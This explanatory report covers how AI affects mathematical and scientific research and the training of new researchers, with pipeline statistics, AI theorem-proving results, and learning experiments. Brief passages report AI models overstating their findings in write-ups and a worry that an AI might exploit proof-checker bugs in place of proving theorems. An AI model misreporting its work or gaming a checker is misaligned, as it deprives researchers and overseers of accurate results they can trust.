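# How AI affects mathematics and scientific research, and whether it displaces the people who would become researchers

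## How do people become mathematicians and scientists, and where could AI interrupt the process?

People become mathematicians and scientists mainly by doing research alongside someone who already knows how. In most countries they earn an undergraduate degree and then a doctorate, which takes several years of supervised research and ends in a thesis. They then take one or more temporary research jobs, known as postdocs, and a minority go on to a permanent post at a university or institute. This sequence is called the research pipeline. Many who complete it become principal investigators, who lead research groups, choose the questions, raise the money and train new researchers.

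AI now does some of the work that beginners learn from. AI systems search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers, and in 2026 they began to prove major theorems. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in scientific discovery, Jedlička (2026) argues that the human role in a project can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Those are roughly a principal investigator's duties, and researchers don't start their careers in that role. This raises a worry about crowding out, where progress in AI reduces human training or careers in research. How justified the worry is depends a good deal on how the research pipeline works, above all who pays the people in it, and for what.

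### The stages in numbers

The fullest recent figures are American, and most come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. NCSES's *STEM Talent* gives the degree counts below, its *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) gives the enrolments, and its *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health* gives the postdoc numbers by field.

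| United States, 2024 | All science and engineering | Mathematics and statistics | Biological and biomedical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees awarded | 793,867 | 24,334 | 128,702 |
| Master's degrees awarded | 289,091 | 12,386 | 23,144 |
| Doctoral students enrolled | 312,148 | 14,031 | 62,357 |
| Doctorates awarded | 45,929 | 2,093 | 9,700 |
| Postdocs employed | 69,877 | 1,238 | 20,234 |

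The first column includes psychology and the social sciences, and its counts of students and postdocs also include health fields. Degrees are counted over a year, but students and postdocs are counted at one moment, so dividing one row by another does not give a person's odds of reaching the next stage. People on temporary visas earned 51% of the 2024 doctorates in mathematics and statistics, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, and many of them probably took their first degree abroad, which makes the rows even harder to compare.

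Many students leave science and mathematics early. Among Americans who started ninth grade in 2009 and later began a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 55% finished one in those fields, 16% finished in another subject and 29% left without a degree. NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* covers 811 people who in 2024 earned doctorates in mathematics, excluding statistics and applied mathematics. As they graduated, 41% had a postdoc lined up, 27% had a job and 30% were still looking. Of those with jobs, 62% were staying in academia, and fewer than a third of these had a tenure-track post, which in the American system is a probationary position that can lead to a permanent one. Multiplying these shares gives about 5%, or some 43 people, who went straight from the doctorate onto the tenure track. For almost everyone else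 who wanted a university research career, the route was a postdoc or a fixed-term teaching job.

Japan has a similar but smaller system. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the lives of bioscience researchers?"), a series on the website BioMed Circus, reports the education ministry's most recent survey, which counted 13,657 postdocs in the 2021 financial year. Their median age was 35, and 77% had terms shorter than three years. By the following April, 17% had moved to a faculty job or another research post, while 68% were still postdocs. The series points out that three years can be just enough time to establish one line of genetically modified mice, breed them and examine the results, so writing the paper has to wait for the next job.

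### Labour in exchange for training

Undergraduates, their families or governments pay for their education. From the doctorate onwards, an institution or a grant pays trainees a stipend, and they work. NCSES defines a postdoc as a temporary position "primarily for gaining additional education and training in research", but postdocs also run the experiments, write the code and draft the papers on which a group's next grant depends. Besides the stipend, trainees get supervision and a publication record, which hiring committees look at first, but they give up higher pay elsewhere. Among new American computer science doctorates in 2024, the median expected salary was $70,000 for those taking postdocs and $180,000 for those going into industry.

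The exchange works because the same hours of work benefit both sides. It also makes universities depend on their trainees, as in South Africa. *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025) reports that the number of enrolled students there grew by 350% between 1996 and 2014, while the number of staff with doctorates grew by 65%. The government's 2019 white paper on science described a "supervisory bottleneck" and credited postdocs with easing it by mentoring postgraduates. A group that does without a postdoc therefore loses someone who trains students as well as someone who does research.

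The work doctoral students do for their funding differs between fields. A teaching assistant runs classes and marks homework, usually at the university's expense. A research assistant typically works on a principal investigator's grant. A fellowship goes directly to the student. In mathematics and statistics, 63% of people who earned doctorates in 2024 were supported mainly by teaching assistantships and 16% by research assistantships or traineeships, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. In engineering, the figures were 10% and 61%. Research assistantships were the main support for 55% in the physical sciences and 40% in biology, where another 35% relied mainly on fellowships.

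The typical American doctoral student in mathematics earns a living by teaching calculus, while the typical engineering student is paid to do research. Postdoc funding follows a similar pattern. The federal government is the main source of support for 54% of biology postdocs but only 25% of mathematics postdocs, 53% of whom are supported mainly by universities' own money. The health department supplied 61% of federal research and development money for higher education in 2024, NCSES reports. The recent cuts to US science funding therefore threaten biology postdocs more directly than mathematics postdocs. Fewer graduate students rely directly on federal support. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, puts the share at about 14% in science, engineering and health, counting half a million master's students.

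The daily work differs as much as the money. A mathematician needs few materials, works alone or with a handful of co-authors, and produces proofs, which any competent reader can check without repeating an experiment. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check it line by line. Supervisors start students on beginner problems, which are open questions easy enough for a student to solve but hard enough to teach research. The supervisor could often have solved the problem sooner alone, but the answer matters less than the student finding it. An AI system that produces the answer in an afternoon can therefore spoil the exercise without replacing any labour the supervisor relied on.

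Laboratory science has larger groups than mathematics, instruments to maintain, and materials that take time to produce. Biology has about one postdoc for every three doctoral students and mathematics one for every eleven, which is a rough sign of the difference in group size. In a laboratory, the principal investigator needs the trainee's output. AI can take over the reading, analysis and drafting, and Jedlička describes "self-driving" laboratories in which AI directs robotic equipment, but software can't shorten a mouse's gestation. Physical work therefore gives the laboratory trainee some protection that the mathematics student lacks. But a grant holder can decide next month to spend a trainee's salary on something else, while a mathematics department can't do that if it needs its calculus sections taught.

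### The shortage of permanent posts came first

Long before AI could do any of this work, universities were training far more researchers than they could keep. *Training the Next Generation of Astronomers* (2009) described astronomers spending four to nine years in two or three successive postdocs before finding a permanent job, and blamed a boom in doctorates without matching growth in permanent jobs. In mathematics, *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) found that 25% of postdocs moving on took tenure-track posts in American departments that award doctorates, and another 9% took them at colleges that do not. Some of the others took another postdoc. The report linked this to a growing reliance on full-time teachers off the tenure track, who are a cheaper way to staff calculus sections.

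Among new doctorates who took a job in the United States other than a postdoc, the share going into academia fell from 56% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. In mathematics and statistics it fell from 73% to 39%, even after a rebound of 12 percentage points in the final year. Part of the fall came from industry attracting graduates rather than from a shortage of academic jobs. The last of these graduates finished by June 2024, too early for AI to have had much effect on demand for them.

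Training more mathematicians does not produce more professors when candidates already outnumber vacancies. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) models this for the United States. Let F be the number of permanent faculty and a the share who retire or leave each year, so there are V = aF vacancies. If there are C candidates, universities hire H = min(V, C) of them, and next year's faculty is (1 − a)F + H. When candidates outnumber vacancies, H = aF, so the faculty stays the same size however many doctorates universities award. The surplus candidates go into the postdoc pool, which people leave only by being hired or giving up. In the simulations, extra graduates accumulate there, and the long-run outcome depends mainly on how fast faculty leave and how many posts universities open.

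The number of faculty stays flat partly by assumption, because the model ties vacancies to departures. Babasola and colleagues took their parameters from published sources or chose them to look realistic, and did not fit them to hiring records. The model does not include AI, but its arithmetic can be extended to it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 professors leave each year and 100 candidates compete for their posts. If AI led groups to employ fewer postdocs and the number of candidates fell to 60, universities would still hire 30. The number of permanent researchers would drop only if universities left posts empty or had fewer than 30 candidates. Many temporary jobs could therefore disappear without reducing the number of professors for many years, though this would still be a loss to the people who would have held those jobs and to the research they would have done.

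### Fewer posts, less practice, fewer entrants

AI could crowd people out of research by three routes, and they leave different traces.

One way is through demand. If a group can do the same work with fewer people, its leader may hire fewer. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* describes the choice a principal investigator faces once literature searches, data analysis and first drafts become cheap, which is whether to keep employing the same number of postdocs or cut staff and buy reagents. Economists call a fall in demand for human researchers because AI does work they did displacement. But cheaper analysis may also make each person at the bench more productive, so that another salary becomes a better use of the grant than before. AI would then complement researchers rather than substitute for them. The relevant evidence is the size of research teams, advertisements for postdocs and the number of doctoral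 places, preferably compared between fields where AI can do many of the tasks and fields where it can do few. Without that comparison, the effects of a budget cut could be mistaken for displacement. Most American mathematics students live on teaching, so software that marks homework, or a fall in undergraduate numbers, could eliminate more of their places than software that proves theorems.

AI can weaken researchers' training even if it eliminates no research jobs. A student who hands her beginner problems to an AI system may finish her thesis on time, with more papers than her predecessors, and still be a weaker researcher. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to a tool and so practising it less. Counting degrees or jobs would not reveal the damage. It would also undermine the exchange described above, because employers could no longer judge a trainee's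 ability from her publications. The useful evidence comes from experiments in which some students practise with AI and others without, and all of them then work unaided. Ideally the test would come months later and would involve open problems, which are much harder to grade than exam questions.

The remaining way AI could interrupt the process is by changing what students expect, even if laboratories and teaching stay the same. A doctorate is a bet on the job market several years ahead, and students who believe that machines will do the research may decide against one, whether or not they are right. Entry can fall sharply without AI. In Japan, the number of new doctoral students, excluding foreign students and people already in work, fell from about 12,000 in 2003 to about 5,000 in 2022. The Japan Science and Technology Agency attributes the fall in people going on to a doctorate to worries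 about living costs during the degree and jobs after it. Surveys of students' reasons and data on applications can help identify the cause of a decline. If applications fall while the number of places holds steady, the cause is applicants' decisions, but if places fall while applications hold up, the cause is funding or demand for labour.

Most people who received doctorates in 2024 chose their path before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so degree counts will continue to reflect pre-ChatGPT choices for several years. First-year enrolment reflects new choices sooner. In 2024, American universities enrolled 51,321 new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health, 2.2% more than the year before.

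## What research can AI now do with little human help?

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The human help involved ranges from an expert guiding the system for months to people doing little more than checking the answer. AI does much worse at research whose results a computer can't check, and in laboratories it still depends on people to choose the questions and prepare the experiments. This difference matters for training future researchers because mathematics students learn on problems whose answers a computer can check, while biology trainees learn by doing laboratory work.

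### The results so far

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. Two years earlier the leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Olympiad problems have known answers and contestants solve them in hours, whereas the results in the table answer open questions. Most of the table's entries come from Understanding AI, Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) and Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). The last entry comes from *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

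| Date (2026) | Open question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture: among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July | Jacobian conjecture: every polynomial map of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse | Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample |
| August | Ten "major open problems" | OpenAI's Astra solved them |
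| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem: can a smoothly flowing fluid reach infinite speed in a finite time? | OpenAI's agents proved that it can |
| 6 October | Hundreds of problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL | OpenAI released 722 manuscripts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, on how regularly the prime numbers occur | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude |
| 24 November | Matrix multiplication exponent, a measure of how hard it is to multiply large matrices | OpenAI announced a proof that it is exactly 9/4 |
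| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem, on operators in infinite-dimensional space | An Anthropic model found a counterexample |

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one before 2026. Pagel also counted how many problems on Wikipedia's list of famous problems were solved each year. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. It depends on which problems Wikipedia's editors consider famous, and it omits problems on which AI failed, so it doesn't give a success rate. But editors' choices are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in one year.

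The October release was the largest. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the halves. A known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. L = BPL is the claim that coin flips add no power to a computer with very little memory.

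Cheaper results drew less attention. In May, Google DeepMind described a system in which a language model proposes the steps of a proof and a computer checks each one. According to The Brief (2026), a site that summarises papers, the system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has judged one AI result equal to a chapter of a doctoral thesis. Work on this scale is much closer than the Riemann hypothesis to the problems that beginning researchers take on.

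### What the people contributed

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero of ζ lies on the line where the real part of s is ½, apart from well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. Equivalently, the number of primes up to x never differs from a smooth estimate, li(x), by more than a constant times √x·log x.

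Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. By his account, he and Claude spent months on it together, and he had the idea of combining two methods that already worked in a simplified setting. He then found the version of the real problem that matched that setting, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov built a function with a zero repeated many times at each point he wanted to count. A function of limited degree has a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so there cannot be too many such points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero. Claude suggested imitating one with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, a length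 that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge works for Anthropic and is an expert in the field, so his account doesn't show how far Claude would have got with a weaker partner.

People directed the Navier–Stokes work more loosely. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians at OpenAI set 10,000 autonomous agents to work on the problem, using a model the company had not released. Pagel compares such systems to a research team in which some agents draw on published mathematics, break the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one, while others supervise them and abandon dead ends. The agents found a flow that breaks down when an outside force pushes the fluid, and OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean. OpenAI's announcement set off a dispute over credit. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved the stronger result that a fluid can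 break down with no outside force.

The invariant subspace problem seems to have needed the least human help. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a continuous linear transformation) on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. In finite dimensions above one, every operator does, because every operator on a complex space has an eigenvector and maps the line through that vector into itself. An internal Anthropic model found an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that has no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, a formal version passed computer checks, and the company posted a five-page paper signed by Claude.

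### How a computer checks 17 million lines

A formal proof, unlike an ordinary one, leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. To prove formally that two odd numbers add up to an even one, the author writes the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, then supplies the number j + k + 1, and the computer confirms that twice this number equals the sum. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and it accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. People can therefore accept the proof without reading it or trusting whoever wrote it.

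People still have to check that Lean has proved the right thing. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks. Experts usually take months to check a major proof, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For the four checks, experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib and not a subtly weaker one. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the work on computers at the University of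 Waterloo and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checkers could also have bugs. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some users worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen a system do this unless somebody asked it to. He had just finished con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

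The Riemann proof was long partly because it was produced in haste. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("Riemann proof code slashed by 99.5%"), reports that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers could remove only about 8% by deleting unused code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof with Claude in about 76,000 lines, which an ordinary computer can check in an hour or two. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a longer formal proof, also completed with AI, which took 200,000 lines to show how to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Alpöge had said that a written version of the Riemann proof would exceed 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't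 Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, estimates about 60,000 pages.

Mathematicians still don't understand the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and one of Lean's best-known advocates, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove. Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, had warned in July that mathematics was "very, very close" to a major result that computers could verify but no human could explain.

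Human experts can follow some AI proofs. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros of ζ stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Experts had unpacked the argument within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Students can still learn from a proof that experts can follow, even if no student found it.

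### Why checkable results came first

Automatic checking makes results easier to find as well as easier to trust. Suppose a system has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on any attempt. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. Roughly ten attempts will be correct, and Lean rejects the other 9,990 using little computation. If the checker is instead a person or another AI model that wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a hundred, about 100 bad proofs will be accepted along with the ten good ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proofs will be right. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so repetition helps less than this example suggests. A reliable checker is still useful, and developers can also use it in training by rewarding a model for each proof that passes.

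Some answers are so easy to check that they hardly need Lean. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fitted in a tweet. A reader can confirm such a counterexample by computing a determinant to check that the map meets the conjecture's condition, then finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse.

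Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The evidence so far suggests that the test also has to be cheap. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Such methods can be compared by a numerical score, but each comparison requires an experiment. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. This was a single task, so the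 percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general, but the overstated write-ups are a reason for caution about relying on a model's own report where no proof checker like Lean can correct it.

### Research without a right answer

Much research has no theorem to prove, so someone has to decide which question is worth asking, which results matter and whether the evidence is good enough to publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from people's unpublished work, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both results. These researchers knew the questions well, but they had also formed their own ideas of a good answer, and two questions are very few.

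Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of one another's work. The standard is one organisation's, and a model that scores 82% may still save an employee a lot of time.

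In a research group, recognising an important result is more a principal investigator's skill than a new student's. An AI system that can do the engineering but lacks this skill will take over a trainee's tasks before the supervisor's, and will leave the supervisor with more output to judge.

### The laboratory

In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which he had developed over months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Pagel reports. Other physicists can check on paper whether the theory is consistent, but they would need measurements to learn whether it describes nature.

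Machines have run some experiments for a long time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, carried them out and revised its estimates of which hypothesis was right. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs in the same kind of loop, and today's self-driving laboratories follow Eve's design. People define the domain, and each round of results determines what the robots test next within it.

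Automated experiments can run only as fast as the materials allow. If a round of experiments takes a day, a laboratory completes 365 rounds a year whatever software it runs, although robots can test many samples in each. Researchers also have to repeat experiments because the results are noisy, whereas a valid proof needs no repetition. King thinks AI could automate Nobel-quality discovery before 2050, but he writes that most current systems automate a single task. He also writes that people remain better at handling the physical world, at the unwritten know-how of experiments and at telling important questions from merely solvable ones. Trainees acquire that know-how at the bench, so it helps protect them from displacement, as physical work does.

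### Forecasts that did not last

Sceptical judgements about AI in mathematics have not held up well. On 12 August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. That was a fair reading of a paper in which Claude had made progress on a related problem about the primes, but Alpöge announced his proof 100 days later.

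In March, Tao expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require either new mathematics or a connection between fields that nobody had yet made. In October he said on a podcast that AI could not touch the problem, and he suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still put the date at 2035 a week before the announcement. Because mathematicians had named the problem in advance as a test, it is hard to argue that AI only solved famous questions that happened to suit it.

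Tao may have been right about the connections. Zador sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and found that the Riemann proof ranged most widely. It covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined different fields. He sorted the steps automatically, partly from file names, and warns that he is not a mathematician. Some of the breadth may also come from background theory that the proof had to build. Experts have so far found no fundamentally new theory in the proof, so it doesn't settle whether AI can build one. Several mathematicians at the July congress in Philadelphia doubted that it can. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal there and then joined OpenAI's safety team, was unimpressed, telling Understanding AI that people had earlier doubted that AI could solve contest problems, and then that it could do research.

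A computer could check the answers to all of these misjudged problems, so they are a weaker guide to how soon AI will manage open-ended research. Epoch's October test gives one small sign of progress on that kind of research. Two newer models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on the same task, but they already had information about the human method and still did not fully match it.

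## Do students still learn to do research when AI can solve beginner problems?

There is little direct evidence on whether doctoral students who rely on AI become worse researchers. The best experiments are short and involve school pupils, undergraduates and programmers. In them, people who let AI give them the answers learned less than people who worked alone, while people whose AI tool gave hints or explanations learned as much or more. Research students are more tempted than these groups to let AI give them the answers, because it can now solve many of the open questions they used to start on.

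### What a beginner problem teaches

Mathematicians learn to judge arguments largely by making bad ones. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) describes an apprenticeship in which students read, talk, attempt problems and fail, and so learn where the real difficulty in a problem lies and which conjectures are worth pursuing. Koberda admits that much of this work is dull or even painful, and that some of the difficulty is wasted time.

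In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, supervisors often find beginner problems in recent papers. Gowers (2026) explains in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that when a paper introduces a new quantity, its author doesn't have time to spend a week or two on every question it raises, so some of the questions the paper lists are probably easy. A student who answers one has solved an officially open problem, which is very encouraging.

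One of Gowers's examples concerns a set of k different whole numbers that are added in pairs, where a number can be paired with itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has five different sums (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), while {0, 1, 3} has six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). In general, the number of different sums can be any whole number from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson had proved that each of these counts can be achieved with whole numbers below 2^k, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do.

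A student would start with Nathanson's proof, which builds the set one step at a time. Written out in full, the construction seems to combine evenly spaced numbers, which have few different sums, with powers of 2, which have as many as possible because no two pairs of them add up to the same number. But powers of 2 double every time, and mathematicians have long known other sets with the same property whose largest member is only about k². Using one of those lowers the bound from 2^k to a multiple of k². For 20 numbers, that means a multiple of 400 instead of about a million. Nobody can do better than a multiple of k², because k(k + 1)/2 different sums do not fit into a shorter range.

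The new theorem is minor, but to find it, a student has to restate someone else's proof, ask what each part is for, and look for a more efficient part that serves the same purpose, probably after trying several that don't. Gowers thinks the improvement becomes obvious only once someone has restated the proof. A student who reads the finished answer skips that step.

### How quickly AI solves these problems

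Around the end of April 2026, Gowers gave Nathanson's question to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found the better set in about 17 minutes. He then tried a harder version that involves adding h numbers at a time instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had worked on a closely related question during a summer research programme for undergraduates, using constructions whose numbers grow exponentially with k.

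The large numbers came from strings of powers such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. Rajagopal used these powers because their sums coincide in only a few ways, which he could count exactly. For example, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 equals 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. But each power is four times the last, so a long string soon contains enormous numbers. ChatGPT replaced the string with separate pairs, u and 4u, and chose the u's so that they produced almost no other coincidences. The pairs keep about half of the useful coincidences without repeated multiplication by 4, so the numbers grow only as a power of k.

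The system took just under two hours on the harder version, and spent two-thirds of that time writing up the results. Gowers says he contributed no mathematics, not even a clever prompt. Rajagopal judged the argument almost certainly correct. He called the first, partial improvement routine, but said he would have been very proud to come up with the idea about pairs after a week or two of thought. Gowers compared this result with a chapter of a doctoral thesis. To reach it, a doctoral student would have had to digest Rajagopal's paper, learn the algebra behind it and search for places to tighten it, and that effort is most of the training.

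Gowers concludes that supervisors can no longer start students on gentle problems. A student's result used to need only to be new and interesting to somebody, but now it also has to be something AI can't prove. He qualifies this by noting that students can use AI too, so their task is to prove something with AI's help that AI can't prove alone. He also notes that combinatorics starts from specific questions more than much of mathematics does. In other areas, people start from a set of related ideas and see where it leads, and Gowers is unsure how well AI can tell which of the resulting observations are interesting.

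He expected his remarks to be out of date within months. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), OpenAI produced its 722 manuscripts in October by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Terence Tao has warned that there is now heavy overlap between the problems graduate students work on and those AI can solve. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted him in September as saying that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising directions. Such secrecy would probably hurt beginners most, because many of their problems come from questions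 other people publish.

Koberda reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a leading supervisor, stopped taking graduate students because he worried that a conventional research project begun now might prepare them for a career that no longer exists in recognisable form.

Solving a beginner problem also used to show that a student had learned something. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, argues that mathematicians have long treated some of their aims as stand-ins for others. Proving new theorems went together with learning to think like a mathematician, so a department could reward the theorems and assume the thinking came with them. Koberda similarly argues that a thesis is now weak evidence of its author's ability, and he would rely more on the oral defence.

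### The same worry in the laboratory

Laboratory trainees learn through work that their supervisors need done. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a senior scientist asking a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results. Working with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data also teaches trainees what a normal result looks like, and without that background they can't tell when a result is surprising. A student who has cleaned twenty sets of readings by hand may know how the instrument drifts as it warms up, and so recognise when an apparent discovery is only drift. A student who receives clean data from an AI system has less chance to learn this.

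Because experiments still need people to do the physical work, trainees may keep their jobs but learn less from them. If an AI system chooses the protocol, analyses the readings and explains why a run failed, the trainee still prepares the samples but no longer works out what went wrong. DeBardeleben doubts that judgement can be cleanly separated from carrying out an experiment, since somebody has to decide whether the instrument is behaving normally and whether the specimen is typical. If he is right, people who work at the bench will keep learning some judgement. But his paper explores a hypothetical world in which machine reasoning is cheap and plentiful, and he offers no data on trainees.

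Principal investigators need the work graduate students produce, so they lose nothing at first if AI produces it sooner. The harm comes later and affects the whole field. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* points out that graduate students have never been only workers, and that training them is also how a field brings new people into its ways of working.

### Experiments on learning with AI

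*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on problems and took a closed-book test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only their notes and textbooks. The second also had a chat tool much like ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. The third had a tool built on the same model but instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, using correct solutions and common mistakes that teachers had supplied.

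Pupils with the plain chat tool scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice but 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving tool scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the textbook group on the test. Many of those with the plain tool had simply asked for the answer, and they did not notice that they had learned less. The practice scores therefore did not show how much pupils had learned. Supervisors and hiring committees face a similar problem with doctoral students, because they mostly see papers written with whatever help was available.

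The pupils were learning standard methods for a test the same day, which is very different from research. Learning an unfamiliar programming tool is a little more like it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant for the coding, and afterwards everyone took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably explains why they were better at finding them.

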